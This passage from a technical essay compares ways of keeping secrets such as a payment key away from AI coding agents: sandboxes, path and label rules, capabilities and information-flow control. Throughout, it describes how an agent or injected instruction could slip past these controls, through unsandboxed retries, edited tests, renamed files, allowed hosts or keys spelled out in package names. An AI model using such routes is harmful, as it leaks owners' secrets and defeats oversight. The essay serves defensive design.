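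The path syntax also changes. In Claude Code's permission rules, `/secrets` means a folder below the rule's anchor, but in its sandbox settings the same text means a folder at the root of the disk.

### What runs outside

Claude Code's file reader, hooks, local MCP servers, web tools, language servers and mods all work outside its sandbox. OpenAI lists app connectors and browser tools among the parts of Codex that have their own controls. To put everything behind one boundary, the owner has to run the harness itself inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox. The boundary must then let the harness reach the model service, or the agent can't work.

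When the sandbox blocks a shell command, Claude Code's agent may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a second model decides, or no one reviews the request. If the owner has already written an allow rule for the command, that rule approves the second run without a prompt, even if the owner meant it only for runs inside the sandbox. The owner can turn these retries off.

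Permanent exemptions are harder to avoid. If the sandbox correctly denies the checkout test the payment key and the owner exempts the test to get it to run, the test then has full access to the disk and the network. The agent can edit the test files as part of its ordinary work, and Anthropic warns about letting an agent write a file and then run it outside the sandbox. Even with an honest agent, the exempted test can write the key to `logs/test.log` again.

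Codex's cloud version avoids some of this by making configured secrets available while it sets up the environment and removing them before the agent starts. This works for a key needed to download dependencies, but not for one the agent needs to run tests.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A malicious package that can open any file but can't reach any host has no way to send out what it reads. With a network connection, it can send the SSH keys to a stranger. A program limited to one approved host but free to write anywhere can change a start-up file or the agent's settings. The next program to load that file runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic concludes that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, although Claude Code lets owners turn off the file limits and keep only the network limits.

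Claude Code first blocks direct network connections. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the outside, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the harness's proxy. The proxy, a program outside the sandbox, checks each requested host name against the owner's list and forwards or refuses the request. Programs that don't support proxies, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an approved host. If the web shop's payment library opens its own connections, the test will fail for this reason too.

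In Codex, turning on network access and restricting it are separate steps. If commands are allowed online and the proxy feature, which is off by default, is not turned on, the commands have unrestricted network access.

By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it judges a connection by the host name the program gives. Cursor also matches only the host. Approving a large shared host such as github.com therefore approves every account on it, including an attacker's. Anthropic adds that a program may be able to give an approved name and reach a different host. Anthropic introduced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts*, where it wrote that sandboxing "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its current documentation says that sandboxing reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary", which fits the mechanism better.

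A list of hosts also doesn't restrict which data may go to which host. If the payment company and the package registry are both on the list, any sandboxed program that has the key can send the key to either. Claude Code has recently narrowed this access in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions for the user. In that mode, a command can have its own list of extra hosts, which only that command can reach, and only while it runs. The test could then reach only the payment company, and the installer only the registry. The proxy can also insert the real key into approved requests, so the test never holds it.

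These limits also don't apply to the harness's own requests to the model provider, which leave from outside the sandbox.

### A path is the name of a place

The kernel's check closes the gaps that came from reading a command's text, but it still protects only what is stored at a listed path. If a key from a denied file also appears in `logs/test.log`, every sandbox described above will let a command read it there unless the owner also lists the log. OpenAI's example profile has a separate line denying a folder called `generated`, because denying a source file doesn't block access to the files a program makes from it. Denying `.env` also doesn't protect old versions of it in the Git history. Codex blocks changes to the `.git` folder but leaves it readable.

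Temporary folders are writable by default in all three products, and other programs also use them, which makes them what Lampson called storage. Cursor has added a Linux option that gives each workspace its own temporary folder instead of a shared one. Path rules can't protect a key in an environment variable, a setting that a process passes to its children, because the variable has no path. Claude Code has a separate list of variables to remove before each sandboxed command.

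The owner could deny the whole `logs` folder, but then the agent couldn't find out why the test failed.

Renaming a file can also defeat a deny rule. If someone renames `.env` to `settings.old`, the pattern `**/.env` no longer matches it. A sandboxed program could do the same if its profile denied only reading and left the folder writable. Renaming a parent folder also defeats an exact-path rule, because it changes the file's path. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions drawn mostly from one desktop harness, Joshi (2026) therefore tells builders to "deny renames and parents too", but marks this rule as believed, not tested. A Linux mount protects better against renaming, because the kernel refuses to rename a covered file from inside the namespace and the mount moves with its parent folder.

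Hard links are the other case. On Unix-like systems, a folder entry is a name that points to a file's record on the disk, called an inode. A hard link is a second entry that points to the same inode. Unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't point to the first name, and neither name is the original. Some backup tools and package managers create hard links to save space. If the web shop's `.env` has a second name in a backup folder, a rule that blocks only the first name leaves the file readable through the second.

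Landlock partly solves this by preventing a restricted program from renaming or linking a file into another folder if the program would gain rights over the file there. This doesn't help with links that existed before the sandbox started.

### Paths or labels: AppArmor and SELinux

Linux developers argued about this weakness for years. SELinux, begun by the US National Security Agency and added to the main Linux kernel in 2003, stores a label with each file's inode. AppArmor identifies files by their paths instead. When its developers proposed it for the kernel in 2006 and 2007, SELinux's developers objected that a name is not a sound basis for security.

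The best argument for labels over path rules comes from renames and hard links. The data a policy protects can have several names, acquire new ones, or appear under different names in different mount namespaces. To know who can read the payment key under a path policy, someone has to know every name it has or could be given. A label is attached to the inode, so if the owner labels `.env` as secret and somebody renames it or links to it, the label remains and the kernel makes the same access decision under every name.

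AppArmor's defenders replied that programs and administrators depend on names. The checkout test loads whatever is at `.env`, so that path needs protecting. Suppose the owner changes the payment key and the editor saves the file in the usual way, by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The new `.env` has a new inode. Under SELinux, it may get its folder's default label, unless the editor copies the old label or the policy has a rule for new files of that name. The key would then be unprotected, even though the file's name is the same. A path rule covers the new file at once. It also works on storage that can't hold labels, and an administrator can read it without learning a second system of names.

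Both approaches have partial remedies. AppArmor controls the creation of hard links so that a confined program can't gain rights to a file by giving it a new name, but a program without a profile can still create such links. SELinux can choose a new file's label from its folder, its name and the process that creates it. Linux kernel developers accepted AppArmor in 2010. Ubuntu uses it by default, while Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux use SELinux.

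Each side is right about a different risk in an agent's project folder. Editors, version control and the agent itself constantly replace project files, which favours paths. But if the agent may be hostile, or an attacker may be directing it, names that the agent can change are a poor basis for access rules. Neither side's design covers the copy in `logs/test.log`, because it has a new inode and a new name. SELinux doesn't transfer the label of what a program has read to what it writes. Protecting the copy takes a different kind of system, in which labels spread to copies.

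### Type enforcement

SELinux's labels follow an older design called type enforcement, which Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (1985) for a secure computer that Honeywell was developing. Every process belongs to a domain, and every file has a type. A central table lists what each domain may do with each type, and the system refuses anything else.

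Unlike the sandboxes above, this can express a rule that lets the test program read `.env` but stops the agent's other commands from reading it.

| Domain | `.env` | Project code | `logs/test.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell | nothing | read, write | read |
| Checkout test | read | read | write |

The test enters its own domain when the shell starts it. The policy specifies which program file triggers the switch, and the kernel moves the process into the new domain as it loads that file, so a child process no longer just inherits its parent's limits. Because the test and the shell are in different domains, the kernel can distinguish the test's reads from the shell's.

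The table still lets the key reach the agent, because the test can write it to the log and the agent can read the log. Boebert and Kain dealt with this problem using what they called an assured pipeline. Their example was a printer that must never print a classified document without its security marking. They gave unmarked and marked documents different types. Only the marking program could turn an unmarked document into a marked one, and the printer could read only marked documents, so no document could bypass the marking program.

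The web shop could do the same with its logs. The test would write a raw log that the agent can't read. A small program in a third domain would read the raw log, remove the key and write a clean log for the agent. The test must not be able to write anywhere else that the agent can read, including the temporary folder. The kernel can guarantee that every log goes through the cleaning program, but it can't guarantee that the program recognises the key. If the test framework prints the key in an encoded form, the program may miss it.

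The agent can also edit the tests. The test runner is an interpreter that executes the test files with the test domain's rights, so by editing those files the agent can change what the runner does with the key. Roy's compiler has a milder version of this weakness, because it has an option to print the source it reads. Type enforcement works best when a program with special rights does one fixed thing, but test runners and build tools are designed to do whatever the project's files specify.

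On a Linux machine with SELinux, loading a policy and defining new types requires administrator rights, and a mistake can stop unrelated programs. AppArmor, which can also give different programs access to different files, requires administrator rights too. Anyone installing an agent on Ubuntu 24.04 or later may run into this requirement, because AppArmor's default policy there stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's instructions have the user add, as administrator, a profile that grants this right to bubblewrap but not to the commands it runs. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock are popular with agent vendors largely because an ordinary user can normally apply them to their own processes, although they lack the central table.

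### Hiding some paths or exposing some folders

By default, the sandboxes treat reads like a deny list does, leaving everything open except the paths the owner thought to block. All three products can also do the opposite. A Codex profile can deny the root of the disk, then reopen the project and a minimal set of system folders with common tools. Claude Code can deny the home folder and reopen the project, or block reads outside the working folders with a single setting. Cursor has had a "workspace" boundary since version 3.23. In the SSH folder, it lets sandboxed commands read only the list of known servers. The boundary also applies outside the shell, since the agent must ask before its own tools read outside the project.

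In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, a principle they called fail-safe defaults, because mistakes are then noticed quickly. If the owner forgets to expose a folder that the build needs, the build fails within minutes, whereas no one notices a folder the owner forgot to hide, because everything still works. The owner also can't list secrets that don't exist yet. A cloud provider's tool installed next month may store a login somewhere in the home folder, and only hiding folders by default covers it in advance.

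Commands break for a while when the operating system enforces the rule, because builds read compilers, caches, certificates and personal settings from all over the disk. Each blocked file can look like a fault in the project, so an owner may give the agent access to too much. One broad entry, such as the whole home folder, undoes the protection. In Cursor, a project's own settings file also replaces the user's choice of boundary, so a downloaded project could restore a looser boundary unless an administrator has fixed the stricter one.

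Exposing only the project is still the better starting point for protecting everything outside it, including SSH keys, other projects and cloud logins. It doesn't protect a secret inside the project, which is why Roy's container blocked none of the fifteen routes. The web shop's owner would have to either expose the project but hide `.env` within it, or move the key to a place outside the project that only the test can reach. The second option is difficult in an ordinary sandbox because every program in it shares one set of permissions, so the agent's next command can open anything the test can.

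## Would it be safer to grant access item by item than to forbid paths?

A capability system gives permissions to individual programs, so the checkout test could read `.env` while the agent's next command could not. Each program starts with references to the few objects it needs and cannot name anything else.

*Early Capability Architectures* dates the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT designed an operating system that would run many users' programs at once. Their system keeps a numbered list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of stored data, and specifies what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an object by its entry number, and the system suspends the program if the list has no such entry. A program that starts another can pass on only capabilities it holds, and it can reduce the rights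 they carry. One purpose of the design was to let a programmer debug a faulty program without risking other files.

Granting access item by item suits language models because they can write any text, including a guessed path. If the harness keeps the list of granted items and the model can refer to them only by number, a made-up number either matches an item the agent can already access or fails.

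### The compiler that overwrote the bills

With ordinary Unix permissions, by contrast, a program presents no credential when it opens a file by name. The kernel decides whether to allow it by checking which user the program runs for. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter.

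Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a folder called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in that folder.
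3. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the customers' billing records.
4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and opened it.
6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had one authority from its user and another from its licence, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

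Tymshare could have made the compiler refuse output files in other folders, but users had good reasons to put output there. The compiler could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. That would have been a deny list, with the upkeep that Roy struggled with nearly fifty years later. Tymshare instead added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

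With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, and the user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file. A user who may not write to BILL would have no write reference to it, so the compiler would need no rule about BILL.

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the web shop's MCP server can read the whole project because it reports on the payment settings, and it also offers a tool that summarises any file, given its path. The harness stops the agent from reading `.env` directly, but the agent passes the path to the summary tool, and the server opens the file with its own authority. The server corresponds to the compiler in the earlier example, and `.env` to BILL. If the tool accepted only references instead of paths, the agent could ask for summaries only of files it could already open.

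The agent is a deputy too, because it acts with its user's authority on text that other people wrote. With capabilities, an injected instruction can affect only the objects the agent holds capabilities for, but it can still lead the agent to misuse one of them.

### Capsicum: file descriptors without global names

A Unix file descriptor, the handle that the kernel returns when a program opens a file, is close to a capability because a program can't forge one but can pass it to another program. It differs from a true capability because the program can also open any path that its user may open, and because even a read-only descriptor lets the program change the file's permissions.

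In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues dealt with both problems in FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Capsicum can wrap a descriptor in a capability that allows only chosen operations from a set of about sixty. A program can make a narrower capability from a wider one but not the reverse. A program can also enter capability mode, in which it loses access to all global names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Its children inherit the mode, and neither the program nor its children can leave it.

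A program in capability mode can still open files inside a folder for which it holds a descriptor. With a descriptor for `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7`, but not `../etc/passwd` or `/etc/passwd`. Capsicum refuses every path containing `..`, even one that would stay inside the folder, because two cooperating programs could otherwise rearrange the folders during a lookup and reach files outside the folder.

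None of this needs administrator rights, and system calls run only a few percent slower. The main drawback is that programs must be adapted. Watson and colleagues changed about ten lines of tcpdump, a network-monitoring tool, and about a hundred lines of the Chromium browser. But most programs find their libraries and settings by path, and even the usual Unix calls for starting a program depend on global names, so Watson and colleagues had to write a special loader that receives the program and its libraries as descriptors.

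### The web shop with handles

Suppose the harness opens the web shop's `src` and `tests` folders and gives the agent's tools a handle for each. `.env` is in the project's top folder, outside both, so the agent can't name it and the owner doesn't have to write a pattern to block it. The same is true of `.env.production`, which the pattern `**/.env` missed.

A sandbox that exposed only those two folders would protect `.env` from the agent equally well. The two approaches differ when the checkout test runs, because the test needs the key and the agent must not have it. Dennis and Van Horn's protected entry point handles this case by letting one program start another at a fixed place. The second program runs with its own list of capabilities, which the first never receives. The harness could give the agent such an entry point to the checkout test.

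The agent can edit the test files, though, so if a test holds the key, the agent could rewrite that test to reveal it. It's better to give the key to a small helper program that the agent can't change.

| Program | Handles it starts with |
|---|---|
| Agent's tools | `src` and `tests` (read and write), an entry that starts the checkout test |
| Checkout test | `src` and `tests` (read), one log file (write), a channel to the payment helper |
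| Payment helper | `.env` (read), a connection to the payment company |

The test sends the helper a trial payment, and the helper adds the key and forwards it. If the payment fails, the test framework logs the request as the test sent it, without the key. The agent can then safely read the log, provided that the helper doesn't return the key and the payment company doesn't repeat it in an error message. No cleaning program has to recognise the key in the log, as one would under type enforcement. Claude Code's proxy, which can insert a key into approved requests, uses the same idea. The drawback is that the shop's checkout code is written to load the key itself, so the owner has to get that part rewritten.

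### Grants that end

The agent in this design still can't read the log, because it has no handle for it. The owner might want to grant that handle only until the test passes.

The harness can revoke an agent's access to the log, even though no one can take a capability back from a program that holds it. It gives the agent a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes each request on to the log, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Once the forwarder is off, the agent still holds its capability, but its requests no longer reach the log. The same is true for any program to which the agent has passed the capability. Redell described this method in 1974, and Miller, Yee and Shapiro use it to answer researchers who concluded that capability systems could not revoke access. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, argues that the supposed proofs against revocation considered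 only how access rights are arranged between programs and objects, and so left out what a program such as the forwarder does with its rights.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, builds revocation into PORTICO, a system for coding agents. For each task, the owner writes a contract that lists the files and tools the agent starts with, others it may request, the events that end each grant, and actions that are always forbidden. In the running example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles for reading and writing it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of tools and rejects any later attempt to use them. The agent can't extend or close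 a grant by announcing that it has finished, because PORTICO counts only outside events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reread the file after the grant had ended, and the other version allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. In six more cases, a planted instruction told the model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to reuse an expired grant. PORTICO stopped all six forbidden actions, which included file writes, Git changes and network requests, while the version without revocation allowed them all.

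The evidence on usefulness is more informative. In 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a file outside the starting set, the agent succeeded in 21% of runs when it could not request more access and in 87% when it could. With a fixed allow list, it succeeded in 97% of runs but went outside the scope of the task in 8%, which never happened with PORTICO. In supplementary runs on real Python projects, the agent succeeded in 31 of 42 runs with revocation and in all 42 without it. Some contracts revoked a grant too early, and the model sometimes didn't request a new one.

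In the main tests, Santos-Grueiro used the same contracts to enforce the limits and to count violations, so PORTICO's record of no violations depends on the contracts being right. The study did not measure how long people take to write a contract.

A grant can also expire after a set number of uses. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) highlights a formal result that limits unauthorised operations by count instead of time, so the limit holds however fast the agent works.

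### Capabilities and policies under the same name

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), another survey, recommends that agents carry capabilities for a single task instead of ambient credentials. Each capability would specify the resource, the operation, an expiry time and whether the agent may pass it on. Several systems now offer something similar, but "capability" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

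*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes. Each agent process has its own list of grants, each of which names a resource and the permitted operations. A grant can expire or be limited to a set number of uses, and a process can pass its grants to a child process only unchanged or narrowed. Agents can load new skills and write their own tools, but Zhang's central rule is that a new tool never brings new access to existing resources. The model can choose among remote services that the owner has registered but can't supply its own address or login. Git has separate permissions, and agents can request only a fixed set of Git operations, because Git's options and settings can start other programs or determine where data goes.

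The runtime completed all 33 of Zhang's scripted tasks and let through 119 effects, none of them unauthorised. With a plain wrapper around the tools, 20 of the 29 effects let through were unauthorised. Because the plans were scripted, these figures measure the runtime's checks and not a model's judgement. Twelve runs with a real model were all safe and successful, though Zhang used only one model configuration. Zhang also removed some protections one at a time. Removing the rule that narrows a child's grants let one unauthorised effect through, but removing the approval check at the point of action let none through, so the tasks don't show what that check adds.

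*Progent* (2025) places a wrapper or proxy between the model and its tools. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the owner writes rules that allow or forbid tool calls under stated conditions, and a language model can help write them for each request. The review warns that automatic updates may loosen the rules when a tool returns an attacker's text. Zhang, citing a May 2026 revision of *Progent*, reports that the system tightens rules automatically but requires approval to loosen them. This addresses the risk if whoever approves a change understands it.

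*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs in a restricted form of Scala. A single library controls access to files, processes and the network, and code can use them only through capabilities it has received. The compiler tracks these capabilities and rejects programs that use language features that could hide one.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro list seven properties that separate true capabilities from other permissions. The two that matter most for avoiding confused deputies are that naming an object should always convey the right to use it, and that a program should have to choose which right it is using.

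| System | How a request identifies a file | True capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | A descriptor, or a name relative to one | Yes, in capability mode |
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* | A capability that the code has received | Yes, inside the restricted language |
| PORTICO | A handle, though some wrappers also accept paths | Nearly |
| Agent libOS | A path, which the runtime compares with the process's grants | Mostly not |
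| Progent | The tool's usual arguments, which the rules check | No |

PORTICO's wrappers take a path and look for a live handle that fits it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn against this, comparing it to trying every key on a ring at a locked door, because the choice of key then no longer reflects a purpose. Agent libOS and Progent can enforce narrow limits, but a request in either system names its target separately from the permission, so a tool that serves several parties can still confuse one party's authority with another's.

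### How a shell brings ambient authority back

A general shell undoes much of this because every program it starts has the user's ambient authority. PORTICO therefore inspects the text of each shell command for files and network hosts, and refuses or asks about commands it can't classify. That text doesn't show the files a test program reads on its own, which is the gap Roy found in deny lists. Santos-Grueiro limits the guarantees to calls that go through PORTICO and relies on a separate sandbox for the rest. In Agent libOS, authorised shells, native programs and local MCP servers can also use the host's authority, and Zhang advises putting them in containers or virtual machines where that matters.

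Starting the shell in Capsicum's capability mode would close the gap, but most build tools would then fail because they find what they need by path. An owner can instead replace the shell with a few fixed services, such as "run the checkout test" and "build the project". This works for an agent that repairs one kind of fault, but coding agents are useful largely because they can run whatever command a job needs.

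### Copies and combinations

Revocation stops future use of an object but doesn't affect copies. Suppose the test still holds the key, as in the original web shop, and the agent gets a temporary handle for the log. While the grant lasts, the agent copies the failed request, including the key, into a file in `src` as a test case. The handle then expires, but the key is now in a folder that the agent can read permanently. It is also in the agent's context, which, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, revocation doesn't change. Short grants are therefore more useful for writing and sending than for reading secrets, because one read is enough to take a copy.

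Two grants that are harmless separately can also allow a leak together. The agent may need the log to find the fault and a connection to the package registry to install a missing library. If one process holds both grants, it can read the key from the log and send it out over the connection. The system allows both actions because it checks each one separately and each has a valid capability. Unlike label rules, capabilities don't track where the outgoing data came from.

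### Confinement by controlling every channel

Critics once claimed that capability systems could not confine programs at all. The best-known argument came in 1984 from Boebert, who proposed type enforcement with Kain a year later. Boebert imagined two processes, only one of them cleared for secret data. The uncleared process has a capability to write to a public file, and it stores that capability in the file. The cleared process reads the file, finds the capability and uses it to copy secrets there.

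Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept the reasoning but reject its premise, which is that a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the cleared process could read the public file without getting a capability from it. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If no path connects a group of programs to the outside at the start, the group can't create one, and the owner can verify this from the initial list of references. KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy helped build, confined programs this way. The restricted Scala does something similar for single functions. Its compiler can guarantee that a function holds no capabilities and so can't open a file or a connection.

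This answers Lampson's confinement problem, apart from covert channels such as timing, but it heavily restricts an agent that needs a network. The connection to a hosted model is itself a channel, so a program that handles the key may return to the harness only what the model provider is allowed to see. Instead of general network access, each process must get a connection to one destination and no access to secrets that destination shouldn't have. In the web shop, the package installer could reach the registry but could not read `.env`, the log or any folder the test can write to, including a shared temporary folder.

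The agent still connects the two sides if it reads a log that contains the key and then tells the installer which package to fetch. An attacker who controls the agent could spell out the key in the names of the packages it requests. Those names are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill. The owner could restrict the installer to a fixed list of packages. If the list had a hundred packages, the choice of package in each request would carry less than seven bits. But the agent could no longer add a library the owner hadn't foreseen.

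## What does information-flow control add to access control?

Deny lists, sandboxes and capabilities all control whether a program may open a resource. None of them tracks where the contents go afterwards, so the web shop's key can still reach the agent through `logs/test.log`.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that the access controls of the time governed each access as it happened but ignored the paths along which a collection of permissions lets information travel. Denning proposed separating the right to read information from the right to pass it on, and using labels to restrict the second. Denning thought that a practical system needs both these labels and access control, which still has to settle matters such as who may run a program.

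### Labels and joins

Denning's model specifies, for any two labels, whether data may flow from one to the other. Data may always flow to its own label. If it may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C, because a program could make the move in two steps anyway. If data may flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. Data may flow in neither direction between some labels, such as those for medical and criminal records.

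Programs combine data, so the model also needs a label for the result. The join of two labels is the lowest label to which data from both may flow. A finite set of labels ordered this way is a lattice if it has a lowest label and every pair of labels has a join.

The simplest useful lattice has two labels, public (0) and secret (1), and data can flow only to an equal or higher label. The join of two labels is the larger one. If the web shop's log has 199 harmless lines and one line with the payment key, its label is max(0, 1) = 1, so the whole log is secret.

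A label can also be a set of permitted readers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the shop's payment records, and Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eli may read its salary records. Only people who may read both sources may read a report made from them:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eli} = {Ben, Chloe}

If one source has three permitted readers and another has four, and only two people may read both, then only those two may read a report that draws on both sources. In this lattice, labels that allow fewer readers are higher. If the sources had no reader in common, nobody could read the report.

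Denning labels data with categories such as medical, financial and criminal, which accumulate when data is combined. A file made from medical and financial records carries both categories, and its data may flow only to places that carry both.

The system can respond to a join in two ways. If the destination has a fixed label, the system refuses any write that would break the flow rule. If the destination's label follows its contents, the system raises that label. Users generally need fixed labels because otherwise, as Denning points out, an unclassified user could raise their own clearance by opening a top-secret file.

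### Integrity labels

Secrecy labels limit where data may go, while integrity labels limit where it may come from, so the flow rule is reversed. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted file, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. A file made from both trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an administrator, Charlie, who edits the script that starts a computer's privileged programs. Other people keep installing software on the machine, so Charlie can't be sure that the editor or the libraries it loads are genuine. He therefore requires every process that changes the script to have an integrity tag meaning "certified by the vendor". An editor with the tag must give it up before loading a library that lacks it, and can then no longer change the script.

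Together, the two rules allow data to flow from A to B if B has all of A's secrecy tags and A has all of B's integrity tags.

### Explicit and implicit flows

A program can pass on information without copying it. In these four lines, `key` is secret:

```
copy = key
mode = "test"
if key starts with "live":
    mode = "live"
```

The first line is an explicit flow because it copies the key. A system that passes labels along with copies will mark `copy` as secret. The flow from `key` to `mode` is implicit. The program puts only fixed words into `mode`, but anyone who reads the variable learns whether the shop uses a live key. That reveals one bit, and a program that ran enough such tests could rebuild the whole key.

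A system can catch implicit flows with a program-counter label, which records how secret the conditions governing the current line are. *Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses one in a library for the Rust programming language. When a program enters a branch that depends on secret data, the label rises to secret, and code inside the branch can assign only to variables that are at least as secret. After the branch, the label returns to its earlier value so that later public work can continue.

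Raising variables' labels as the program runs is not enough. If the shop uses a test key, the fourth line never runs, and `mode` keeps its public label. A reader who finds "test" there has still learned something about the key. Denning takes the problem further with a program by Fenton, which copies a secret bit `a` into a public variable `b`:

```
b = false; c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
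```

If `a` is true, the program skips the assignment to `c`, which stays false and public. The last line then sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because the line tests only `c`. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, but the program then skips the last assignment, so `b` stays false and public. Either way, `b` ends up public and equal to `a`.

The system has to account for the assignments that didn't run, so it has to examine the program beforehand. In Denning's solution, the compiler finds every variable that a branch could change and inserts instructions that raise those variables' labels whichever way the branch goes. A compiler can also reject an insecure program outright, as Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* proposed.

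Checking in advance also prevents a leak through refusals. A program with access to a secret number could be written to break the rules that many times, and someone with access to the error log could learn the number by counting the refusals. Denning considered not recording them, but that makes faults harder to find.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Noninterference, the strict standard, requires that two runs of a program that start with the same public data but different secrets produce the same public results. The four-line program fails this standard if `mode` is public, because a live key and a test key give different results.

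Explicit secrecy is weaker. It requires only that the operations on the path one run followed don't carry secret data into a public place. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) defines it formally. Let g be the function that summarises the operations along the path, and let d₁ be the data at the start of the run. For any other starting data d₂ with the same public part as d₁, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must have the same public part.

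Suppose the program runs with the key `live_7`. It writes the key to `copy` and the word "live" to `mode`. Explicit secrecy keeps this path fixed, so applying the same operations to `test_3` still writes "live" to `mode`. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy if `copy` is secret and `mode` is public. It fails noninterference because running it again with `test_3` would write "test" to `mode`.

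Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proved in *Explicit Secrecy* that the core rules of several popular taint trackers provide explicit secrecy. Ordinary taint tracking doesn't provide noninterference, because it doesn't follow implicit flows. *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026), which checks descriptions of how data passes through Go functions, still excludes implicit flows.

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) also uses an intermediate standard called observable secrecy, which covers assignments that run inside a branch that depends on a secret, but not assignments that the program skips. It would catch the four-line program when the key is live but miss it when the key is a test key.

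*Wanilla* (2025), which checks WebAssembly programs for noninterference, notes that some analyses ignore implicit flows to run faster and produce fewer false alarms. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) calls this arguably reasonable for work such as malware analysis and attack detection, where speed and precision matter more than a complete guarantee.

Whether explicit secrecy is enough for an agent depends on which leaks the owner wants to prevent. The checkout test leaks the key by copying it into a log, which taint tracking can catch. A malicious package can be written to leak the key through branches that depend on it, so an owner who wants protection from hostile code needs more than explicit secrecy.

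### Who may lower a label?

Strict noninterference would make the payment key useless, because the payment company has to receive it. It would also rule out password checks, because each check reveals one bit about the stored password. Practical systems therefore allow declassification, the authorised lowering of a secrecy label. The equivalent for integrity is endorsement, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted.

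In older systems, only a security officer could create tags and decide who may remove them. Decentralised information-flow control lets ordinary programs do both. In Flume, which Krohn and colleagues built, a program that creates a tag t receives the capabilities t+ and t−.

| Capability | For a secrecy tag | For an integrity tag |
|---|---|---|
| t+ | Add the tag, so that the process can receive secret data | Add the tag, which endorses the process's current state |
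| t− | Remove the tag, which declassifies what the process has seen | Remove the tag, so that the process can accept less trusted data |

The creator can keep these capabilities, pass them to chosen programs or make one of them available to everyone. If many programs may process a secret but few may release it, the creator makes t+ available to everyone and keeps t−.

Krohn and colleagues show how two people can share part of their data this way. Alice's calendar has the tag a, and Bob's has b. To find a meeting time, Bob starts a program with both tags and gives it b−. The program reads both calendars, removes b and writes the possible times to a file tagged a. Bob has released what the file reveals about his calendar, but only Alice can release the file, because it may also reveal something about hers.

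It can be hard to tell how much a release reveals. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues) describes an operating system that can confine a virus scanner. The scanner reads private files but can't send anything to the network. A separate program, wrap, passes the scanner's report to the user's screen. The later journal version warns against publishing even a one-bit answer to whether any file is infected, because a malicious scanner could use that bit to encode something else about the files.

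### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Operating systems can avoid analysing a program's branches by labelling the whole process. Once a process may have read a secret, the system restricts everything the process writes. This covers implicit flows too, since the restriction applies whichever branch the process took. Denning noted this advantage in systems from the early 1970s. However, the process stays restricted even when its next output has nothing to do with the secret, which leads to label creep.

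Asbestos, HiStar and Flume combined process labels with decentralised declassification, whereas SELinux leaves policy to an administrator.

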